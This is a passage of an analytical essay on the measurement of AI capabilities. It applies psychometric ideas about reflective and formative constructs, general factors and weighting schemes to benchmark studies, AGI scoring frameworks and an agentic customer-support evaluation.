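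With only three subskills, this prediction is nearly impossible to contradict. There are three correlations and three κ's, so some set of κ's will usually reproduce the correlations exactly. For example, suppose again that tool use and planning correlate at 0.7 and that error recovery correlates at 0.1 with each. Then

κ² for tool use = 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.7

and planning has the same value, while κ² for error recovery is only 0.014. The model fits perfectly, yet g accounts for 70% of the variance in two skills and about 1% in the third. An evaluator who reported only the fit would be claiming a general agentic capability that has almost no effect on error recovery. Four subskills have six correlations and four κ's, which leaves two restrictions to test. Six subskills leave nine.

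The model also predicts that if a new training method works only by raising g, every subskill will improve in proportion to its κ. A rise in a formative construct, such as life stress in *Formative and Reflective Models*, does not imply that all its indicators rise together.

One advantage of the rival model is that a developer could gain little by dropping a weak skill from the list, because the remaining skills would still measure g, though less precisely.

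### Are such constructs invalid?

Lee and Cadogan think nobody should use this model. In the same article that told researchers to include the weights in a formative construct's definition, they call higher-order reflective constructs invalid and warn that such constructs damage theory. They recommend several replacements, including the formative model. *Fallacy of higher-order reflective constructs* (2022) likewise argues that there is no sound rationale for scales that are reflective at the highest level.

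Temme and Diamantopoulos (2016) defend these models in *Higher-order models with reflective indicators*. They report that critics have called the models "misleading", "meaningless" and "needless", and they call the critics' arguments conceptually and statistically flawed. Some of the criticisms rest on better premises than others.

Distinct skills can share a single cause, so the models are not misleading on that account. Suppose the lamps in an old house dim, the fan slows and the oven cools at the same moments. A drop in the mains voltage explains all three changes, even though the appliances are different. In the equation, δ_i keeps the subskills distinct even when g affects them all.

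A narrower version of the charge does hold, in that "agentic capability" is a misleading name for g. With every κ at 0.77, g accounts for about 60% of the variance in each subskill. If a system recovers badly from errors because nobody trained it on failed commands, the weakness is in δ and g is unaffected, but most people would still call that system less agentic.

Critics who call the models meaningless have to assume that a construct without items of its own has no content beyond what its subskills share. They are partly right, because nobody can measure g separately, as an electrician can measure the voltage in the house example. The factor might therefore be a skill, the quality of the training data or simply the size of the model. This is a good objection to researchers who extract a factor, give it an impressive name and stop there, but it doesn't apply to those who propose what g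 is and then look for it by other means.

The last charge holds only if the subskills and their correlations already contain everything the higher-order model could add. That is true with three subskills, for the reason given above, but not with six, because the model's nine restrictions could then turn out to be wrong. The model is therefore legitimate, as Temme and Diamantopoulos argue, though its critics are right that a good fit is far too little evidence for it.

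### Human intelligence as a test case

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman explained this with a general factor. If that factor is a cause, something about a person, perhaps the speed or efficiency of their brain, helps with vocabulary, mental rotation and arithmetic.

In *Process Overlap Theory*, the psychologists Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway (2016) offer a different explanation for why test scores correlate. They argue that each test item calls on several mental processes. Some are specific to verbal or spatial material, while others, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, are useful for many kinds of test. Scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of these processes. In their model, the narrower abilities are reflective but the general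 factor is formative, meaning that it summarizes those abilities and doesn't cause them. This makes their model of human intelligence Type II in the Jarvis typology.

Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that overlap between tests can produce a general factor even when no process is common to all of them. Suppose there are fifteen unrelated processes in three groups of five, P, Q and R. One test draws on P and Q, another on P and R, and a third on Q and R, and each score is the sum of ten processes. Any two tests share five of their ten processes, so they correlate at 0.5. A general factor with every κ at 0.71 fits these correlations perfectly, although no process affects all three tests. The difference from a real common cause would appear only if someone trained the processes in P, which would raise the first two scores but not the third.

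Process overlap theory adds a bottleneck. Someone who can't keep the instructions in mind will fail a verbal puzzle however large their vocabulary. In its simplest form, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(general processes suffice) × P(specific processes suffice)

Increasing the specific processes' chance of sufficing from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.45 if the general processes suffice half the time, and from 0.60 to 0.90 if they always suffice. Test scores should therefore depend more on specific abilities, and correlate less with each other, among people whose general processes rarely fail. A general factor with the same κ's for everyone doesn't predict this difference.

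The agent tests have a similar bottleneck if a model fails error recovery items because it formats its tool calls incorrectly. Tool use and error recovery scores would then correlate across models even if the skills were otherwise unrelated.

In the human case, both theories predict that test scores correlate positively, so finding this pattern in another large set of scores would not favour either theory.

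### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Kearns ran the largest of the AI studies, analysing 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The study used the models' scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Correlations between pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest was between two subtasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list.

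In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. This factor correlated with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the usual measure of size, with an R² of 0.474. Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" instead. In that model, size influences several capabilities, which then influence the test scores, along with measurement error. The fitted version has no dominant factor, and its three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

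But the results don't show that accounting for size removed the dominant factor, because Kearns's structured model, unlike the ordinary one, also transforms the scores to allow for S-shaped growth with size. A version with the transformation but no size term has almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a higher-order general factor could still underlie them.

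The evidence that the structured model predicts better is also weak. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and used the other 18 to predict how the best-scoring fifth of AI models would do on it. The structured model beat a method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the other method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

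Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. The data were a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 421 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main tests used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

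The benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared each factor's strength with what random data of the same size would produce. The first factor scored 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79, but the second scored 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

Zhu also extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance and correlated with release date (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7.

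Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks better than a simple average did in Zhu's linear tests, although the results so far look like one capability that improves with time. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, the three factors explained 80.8% of the variance and the average explained 77.1%. The gain was small but clearly above zero, and the eight other benchmarks showed a similar one. With tree-based methods, which divide the data at thresholds, the simple average did better, but those methods fitted the economic benchmarks worse overall.

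Zhu takes the gain as a sign that the benchmarks have structure that a single index misses, but it is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks. If one factor lay behind all twelve benchmarks, the best estimate of it would give more weight to the benchmarks that measure it well. A simple average weights them all equally, so three factors could outperform it partly through better weights, even if there were no second capability. A fairer comparison would be with the best-weighted single factor. Zhu did test the first of the three factors alone, which explained only 11% of the variance, but a factor from a three-factor solution is not the same as a general factor fitted by itself.

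In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the higher-order model directly, using about 4,200 models' answers to individual items from the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures on repeated samples of items. In one, each benchmark had its own factor, and these factors could correlate freely. In another, a general factor had to explain all fifteen correlations between the benchmark factors. Both had a median comparative fit index of 0.76, so the second structure's nine additional restrictions barely worsened the fit. This is the best answer to the objection that higher-order factors are unnecessary. But both structures fit poorly by the usual standard of 0.95.

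The structure that Hardy and colleagues preferred is a bifactor model, in which g affects the items directly. In the higher-order model, g can reach an item only through a subskill. Substituting one level into the other gives

x_ij = λ_ij·κ_i·g + λ_ij·δ_i + ε_ij

so the effect of g and the effect of δ_i must have the same ratio, κ_i, for every item of a subskill. The bifactor model drops this requirement. The errands puzzle could then depend mostly on general ability, and the project schedule mostly on planning. The bifactor model's fit index was higher, at 0.80, but a model with fewer restrictions usually fits better. On answers held out from the analysis, the two were nearly tied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bifactor model scored 0.95 and the higher-order model 0.94.

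None of the six structures is formative. Hardy and colleagues diagram the composites that leaderboards use beside the matching latent models, and note that each pair differs in causal direction. But a composite places no constraints on the correlations among its parts, so the results can show only which reflective model fits best, not whether the upper level is reflective.

### Whether the subskills hold up

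Both models of the upper level need subskills that are real and separate. This requires discriminant validity, meaning evidence that measures of supposedly different skills do not measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this evidence by running 56 benchmarks on 53 AI models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. After excluding eight that were saturated or sensitive to answer format, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts did.

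Benchmarks of the same capability mostly did not agree more with each other than with benchmarks of other capabilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Individual answers gave a similar result when Desai and colleagues predicted held-out answers to pairs of benchmarks, assuming either one hidden skill for both or a separate skill for each. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, assuming separate skills improved prediction by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark.

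This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same skill. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the dominant general dimension. If g affected both skills with κ's of 0.95, the skills would correlate at 0.90 and produce almost the same rankings, but each would still have a part of its own that training could change. But the result means that an evaluator can't establish two subskills just by giving two groups of items different names.

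How benchmarks are scored can affect their correlation more than what they test. When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly pairs of benchmarks correlate, sharing a score format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge free-form answers were especially likely to correlate with each other. In the running example, if a language model graded every planning item and every tool use item was graded against a fixed answer key, the two sets might appear to measure different skills only because of the grading.

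Some concepts did separate clearly. Models that score well at refusing harmful requests tend to score badly at avoiding needless refusals, and treating the skills as separate improved prediction for such pairs by 0.062. A general safety factor that improved both skills would make the two scores correlate positively, so it can't be the main cause of this pattern. A composite can still include both, and a buyer who wants a model that refuses only when it should has good reason to combine them. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate.

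In a reflective model, two items should no longer correlate once the analysis accounts for the skills behind them. If they still do, the items are locally dependent. Hardy and colleagues found that local dependence persisted under every structure they tried, including between items from different benchmarks. For example, an AI model that doesn't follow formatting instructions might fail both a mathematics item and a reading item because of it. As in the earlier example with a shared harness, local dependence makes a set of items look more reliable than it is.

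They also shuffled the items among the benchmarks at random and refitted the models. The more flexible structures still fitted well, which suggests that the benchmark an item belongs to explains only part of how the items group together. Once the bifactor model had accounted for g, most of the benchmark factors had little reliable variance left. Median reliability was 0.85 for g and 0.68 for instruction following, but below 0.30 for four of the six benchmarks. These figures come from samples of items, and reliability would be higher for the full benchmarks. Still, an evaluator who publishes six separate scores may be reporting one general score six times, with a little extra information about instruction following and mathematics.

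### Why strong correlation doesn't settle the direction

Suppose there is no general ability at all, and each subskill simply improves over time because developers keep working on all of them. With z for release date, a_i for its effect on subskill i and u_i for everything else,

η_i = a_i·z + u_i

This is the equation of the rival model with z in place of g. If z has a variance of 1 and the u's are unrelated, the subskills correlate at a_i·a_j. Model size or training data quality could equally be z, and so could a shared origin, since many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models.

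Finding that the general factor tracks size or date doesn't refute the rival model either, because size might increase g, which then improves the subskills. Kearns's figures allow a rough check. If the dominant factor were only a proxy for size, the correlations among subtasks should nearly vanish once size is taken out. When Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Now suppose that size accounts for 47.4% of the variance in g and affects the subtasks only through g. The correlation that remains should be

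0.64 × (1 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.474) = 0.48

The match is striking, but it rests on averages and should be interpreted cautiously. It also doesn't prove that g exists, because model size and training data could each directly affect all the subtasks and produce the same correlations.

Researchers who study people face the same difficulty. In *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, Brauer, Day and Graham (2026) examined self-control in data from 30 countries. They argue that high loadings and good fit can't reliably show whether a construct is reflective. Their stricter tests ruled out a single reflective trait but did not settle whether self-control was a formative construct or a fiction. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* adds that researchers usually use data collected at a single time to establish that a scale has one dimension, and generally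 ignore causal effects when they do. Such effects matter here, since tool use and error recovery could correlate simply because tool use helps with error recovery.

Evidence about what happens when something changes is more useful. Hardy and colleagues estimated how model size and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) relate to g and to the part of each benchmark score that g doesn't explain. The estimates are in latent-scale units.

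| Part of performance | Ten times more parameters | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −0.08 | 1.82 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.07 | −0.66 |
| Multi-step "soft" reasoning (MuSR) | 0.04 | −1.03 |
| Mixed hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | −0.05 | −0.03 |

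The effects of model size roughly match the rival model's predictions. Larger models do better on the general factor, and apart from an extra gain in knowledge, size has little further effect on the separate skills. Instruction tuning, by contrast, is associated with much better instruction following, worse soft reasoning and a slightly lower general factor. If training affected the skills only through the general factor, they could not move in opposite directions.

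These comparisons are among released models, so they may partly reflect which models developers chose to tune. The estimates for soft reasoning and science also varied a good deal between samples of items. Still, the comparisons suggest that the answer may depend on what changes the skills. More parameters could improve a general ability, while a particular kind of training could change one skill at a time.

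### When the choice changes the ranking

The two models can both be true. A general factor, g, might cause tool use, planning and error recovery, and an evaluator could still define agentic capability as C, a weighted sum of the three. In that case g explains why the subskills correlate, and C measures how much of the desired mixture a system has. The two models differ in whether "agentic capability" refers to g or to C.

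For many systems this makes little difference to the ranking. The best linear estimate of g from the three subskills gives each a weight proportional to

κ_i / (1 − κ_i²)

so a skill counts for more when it depends heavily on g and has little variance of its own. If all three skills correlate at 0.9, the κ's are equal and so are the weights. Compare that estimate with the composite for unattended work, which gives error recovery half the weight. Across models, the two scores correlate at 0.998.

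With the earlier, weaker correlations (0.7 between tool use and planning, 0.1 for the other pairs), the estimate of g puts 49% of the weight each on tool use and planning, and only 2% on error recovery. Its correlation with the composite for unattended work drops to 0.74.

Two rankings can correlate highly overall and still differ greatly near the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by g, their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by g. Part of the difference arises because their estimate of g also adjusts for who submitted a model and how it was tuned.

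Models with uneven skills move most between the composite and the estimate of g. Suppose the three skills have the same mean and spread across all the models tested, and the estimate of g is on the same scale as the subskill scores. A model that scores 90 on tool use, 60 on planning and 30 on error recovery then gets a g estimate of 74, and one that scores 30, 60 and 90 gets 46. On the composite for unattended work, they get 52.5 and 67.5. The composite is still the better guide for overnight work, but a company might prefer the estimate of g for predicting how the two models would do on a skill nobody had tested yet, provided that g affects that skill.

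## General intelligence scores built from ability domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and splits this into ten domains worth 10% each. Each domain consists of narrower abilities, each worth a fixed share of the 10%. A grader decides how many points a system earns on each ability and adds up the points.

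| Domain | Narrow abilities and their weights (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
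| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaningful content 3, verbatim content 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetics 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
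| Speed | Ten abilities at 1 each, from reading speed to moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Theory of mind means working out what other people know or believe, and adaptation means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Long-term memory storage covers what a system should remember from earlier sessions, such as yesterday's conversation.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report. The difference must come from working memory, since the other nine domains have the same values in both papers. Two graders could easily differ by more than one point, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to test systems by hand and reach their own estimates.

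Both scores are now old, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence with the tests researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But mathematics can't raise the AGI score further, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for it. Any gains in the score would have to come from domains such as memory, vision and hearing. The AGI Society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

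Because each domain has a cap, a system reaches 100% only with full marks on every narrow ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the looser claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and found that it failed under this kind of definition. The need for full marks also means that the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI. They do affect estimates of how close it is, such as the suggestion in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that we are already halfway to AGI.

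### A general factor in the theory, an average in the score

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses of human test scores. It has three levels: dozens of narrow abilities, about 16 broad ones such as fluid reasoning, and a general factor, g, at the top. Psychologists infer each higher level from correlations at the level below, so the theory is reflective throughout. (Whether g really causes those correlations is the dispute covered in the previous section.)

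Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from CHC theory, but they compute the AGI score by adding up the domains rather than estimating g. They weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth" and call these weights one of many possible configurations. This is a legitimate way to define a composite, but the evidence for CHC theory doesn't support it. Factor analysis can show that reasoning and working memory are separate but correlated abilities in people, but not that each should count for 10% or that adding them up gives general intelligence.

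When domains are weighted equally, the total score also depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between them. According to *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so long-term memory gets 20% of the total. If the two were one domain and all nine domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score 61% without any change in what it can do.

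The correlations between abilities in humans don't have to hold for AI. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

### Is each domain a single ability?

In CHC theory, each broad ability is a common cause of narrower ones, whereas each domain in the AGI score is a fixed-weight sum of them. The AGI score then adds up the domains, so, as with "coding" in an earlier section, it reduces to a single weighted sum, here of 47 narrow abilities. Some of the weights are hard to defend. Planning counts for 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while retrieval fluency, which includes listing uses for a pencil, counts for 6%.

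There may still be a reflective level lower in the hierarchy. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for credit. This approach makes sense if a subskill such as speech recognition is an ability that should produce good results on any transcription test. On this reading, the AGI score is a reflective-formative construct with 47 subskills. But the published tables list only the whole points graders awarded, without loadings or reliabilities, so readers can't tell how much error each subskill score contains.

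Some domains are more plausible as single abilities than others. General knowledge looks like a collection of separate topics, because an evaluator couldn't replace the history questions with more science questions and still cover the same ground. Long-term memory retrieval combines fluency with avoiding made-up facts, and the two might even be negatively correlated if systems that answer more readily also invent more. In that case retrieval couldn't be treated as a reflective domain, though its two scores could still be summed.

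It is less clear whether auditory processing is a single ability. GPT-5 has full marks for speech recognition, two points out of three for voice, and zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. These scores alone don't rule out a single ability, since some of the tasks may just be harder, as calculus is harder than arithmetic. To find out, an evaluator would need scores from many systems, because with only two, any two scores that both differ between the systems correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

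The domains also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory together. GPT-4 could neither perceive nor generate images, so it lost all 10 points for visual processing and the 4 points for visual working memory. The ability to handle images therefore effectively counts for at least 14% of the total score.

### Weights from research on human intelligence

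Reynolds objects that equal weights treat very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing between sessions can't build on its experience. Reynolds would give more weight to the domains that are more central to general intelligence:

w_i = m·G_i + (1 − m)·S_i

G_i is the domain's g-loading, which measures how strongly the ability correlates with g across people. S_i is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on this one. Reynolds rescales both so that each sums to 1 over the ten domains, and varies m from 0.6 to 0.9 to show how much the result depends on it.

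As an illustration, Reynolds gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% to reading and writing, and 12% to working memory. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval get 7% each, and speed gets 6%.

These weights work against the objection that motivated them. Memory storage counts for less than before, so GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 64%. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks in every other domain would go from 90% to 93%. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028. With equal weights, a score of 95% requires at least half marks in every domain. With Reynolds's weights, a system could score 95% with only 29% of the marks for memory storage.

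G-loadings describe differences among people, so even an indispensable ability can have a modest loading. Nearly every healthy adult can remember something overnight, so the loading for memory storage depends on differences between better and worse memories. It gives almost no information about what happens to a mind with no long-term storage.

Loadings would be relevant if the aim were to estimate g. They would then have to come from AI systems, and each ability's weight would follow the previous section's formula, κ/(1 − κ²), where κ is the ability's loading. An ability with a loading of 0.8 would count 3.3 times as much as one with a loading of 0.5. Weights proportional to the loadings make it count only 1.6 times as much.

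A formative score can use human loadings as weights, since its author can define it with any weights, but the loadings don't show that those weights are right. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional because, on his account, general intelligence is more than a sum. He describes it as a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together, as reproduction and shared ancestry do for the traits of a species. He wants to refine the weights with experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability and measure the effect on the others.

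Such experiments would be valuable, but using their results to set weights risks counting the same benefit twice. If better memory storage improves a system's knowledge, the knowledge score already includes that improvement, and giving memory storage more weight because it helps knowledge would count the improvement again.

### Stability across sessions

Reynolds also objects that a single round of testing can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. He proposes that evaluators repeat the tests in fresh sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, rephrase the questions, and remove aids such as document search or a long context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once).

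Three indices summarise the results. The first uses the correlation r between the ten domain scores before and after a change in conditions. The second measures how much newly taught material the system retains, and the third measures whether its errors decrease over repeated attempts.

The correlation ignores the overall level, so a system whose scores all halved would still look perfectly stable. Reynolds therefore reports the average drop separately. The index is also easy to misread. It equals (1 + r)/2, so 0.5 means the two profiles are uncorrelated, although Reynolds describes that value as only halfway to uncorrelated.

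A model with fixed parameters and no stored memories starts a fresh session in the same state whether a minute or a week has passed, so any fall in its reasoning score must come from random error or the loss of earlier context. Delays matter for systems that keep memories between sessions, but for them the retention index measures much the same thing as the memory storage domain.

Removing a system's aids makes for a more informative test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength hides a weakness, such as when a long context window is used in place of long-term memory. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, two systems both score 80% on retrieval with their aids, but without them one falls to 65% and the other to 20%. That difference would matter to a buyer whose documents or tools sometimes fail.

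### Changing the averaging rule

Fourati accepts the ten domain scores and objects to the way Hendrycks and colleagues combine them, because an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. His alternative is the generalized mean of the n domain scores s_i:

M_p = (Σ s_i^p / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains pull the result down more, and at p = 0, M_p is the geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati's preferred measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. For GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58, the geometric mean is 16 and the preferred measure is 24.

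The 16 is largely an artefact. A product that includes a zero is zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.157

Other floors give very different results:

| Value used for memory storage (out of 100) | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
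|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 46.3 |

Fourati describes the scores as running from 0 to 100 with a floor of 0.000001, which would give a result of 9.9. The published result of 16 requires the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1.

We can't tell from the data which row is right. Graders score each domain out of ten in whole points, so a system that remembered 3% of what a person would might well get a zero. The preferred measure is less sensitive, but it still rises from 22 with a true zero to 36 with a floor of 1.

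This sensitivity also creates a strange incentive to pursue small gains in the weakest domain over large gains elsewhere. If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from nothing to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would jump from 16 to 39. Raising its visual processing score from 40 to 100 would bring the mean only to 17.

Fourati supports the score of 24 by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence because test percentages depend on how hard the questions are, and an easier reasoning test would have matched the score of 58 instead.

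He also applies the geometric mean inside the domains. GPT-5's reasoning score then drops from 70 to 19 because of a zero for adaptation, which makes up a tenth of that domain. With a floor of 1, the reasoning score would be 48.

His underlying worry is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores. Printing the lowest domain score beside the average would warn readers in much the same way as the geometric mean, without an invented number.

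### A profile with directly tested combinations

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and propose reporting a system's standing on each, without combining them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties. The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to measure it on every kind of task.

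The evaluator gives the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Within a faculty, the evaluator can combine the task results, which makes the lower level formative, or fit a statistical model that estimates a hidden skill from them, which makes it reflective.

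Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a system right at the median could match or beat far fewer people on all ten at once. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 among people and the scores were normally distributed, that share would be about 9%.

The framework departs most usefully from the AGI score in how it treats problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues call these composite faculties, but test them directly instead of computing them as weighted sums of the other eight. An evaluator could then treat problem solving as a construct with the eight basic faculties as causes and, because it has several tasks of its own, estimate its disturbance. Suppose two systems have the same eight scores, but one solves 70% of the problems and the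 other 50%. Any weighted sum of the eight would be the same for both. Direct testing reveals the gap, which might come from how well each system combines its faculties, from something missing in the list, or from measurement error.

Estimates of the effects of eight faculties would be rough with data from perhaps a few dozen systems. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles only with hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

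Burnell and colleagues also differ from Reynolds about what to test. Reynolds wants scores that hold up when the aids are weak or missing, whereas Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, much as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

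A company deciding whether to deploy a system will usually care about how it performs with tools. Burnell and colleagues consider even a complete cognitive profile insufficient for that decision and also want end-to-end tests of the actual work.

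## Agentic and scientific capability as two-level constructs

Evaluators usually measure agentic capability with end-to-end tasks, so they start with a success rate and must infer the skills behind it. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, did this with twelve models from seven developers. Each model acted as a customer support agent for CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts, and could search and edit the shop's records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. People with customer support experience wrote the 150 tasks, which range from counting a month's refunds to working out why a customer's processor, motherboard and memory are incompatible. A language model graded the results against detailed rubrics.

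GPT-5.2 did best in December 2025, completing 61% of tasks. GPT-5 completed 57%, but with 150 tasks that gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro completed 27%, up from 4%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the kinds of failure are now more interesting than the scores.

Ritchie and colleagues sorted the failures into five levels, from most basic to most advanced: tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness (keeping to the facts of the task) and common-sense reasoning. Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and stronger ones mostly at groundedness and common sense.

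### From failures to subskills

This list of failure types isn't yet a measurement model, because no level has its own items. Ritchie and colleagues graded whole tasks and then assigned the failures to levels, and that method alone could produce much of the pattern.

Suppose two models each get 60% of common-sense judgements right when a task gets as far as needing one. The weaker tool user uses its tools correctly on 50% of tasks and the stronger on 95%, and nothing else goes wrong. The weaker model fails 50% of tasks at tool use and another 20% at common sense, while the stronger fails 5% and 38%. Common sense then accounts for 29% of the weaker model's failures and 88% of the stronger model's, although they are equally good at it. Dividing common-sense failures by the number of tasks that reached a common-sense judgement gives the correct failure rate, 40%, for both. Ritchie and colleagues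 plan to count the failures at each level but have not yet published the counts.

The labels also overlap, so similar mistakes can be labeled differently. Nova 1 Pro made two mistakes that both put the wrong kind of value into a search. It once entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID, which counted as a tool use failure. Entering a product's name as the product's ID counted as a planning failure, because the model should have looked up the ID first.

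To turn the list into a two-level construct, an evaluator could define agentic capability as how well a system does multi-step office work with tools and without supervision. Each subskill then needs test items on which the other skills don't affect the result. The failures in this table come from CoreCraft, and the items are illustrative. Adaptability is close to error recovery in the running example.

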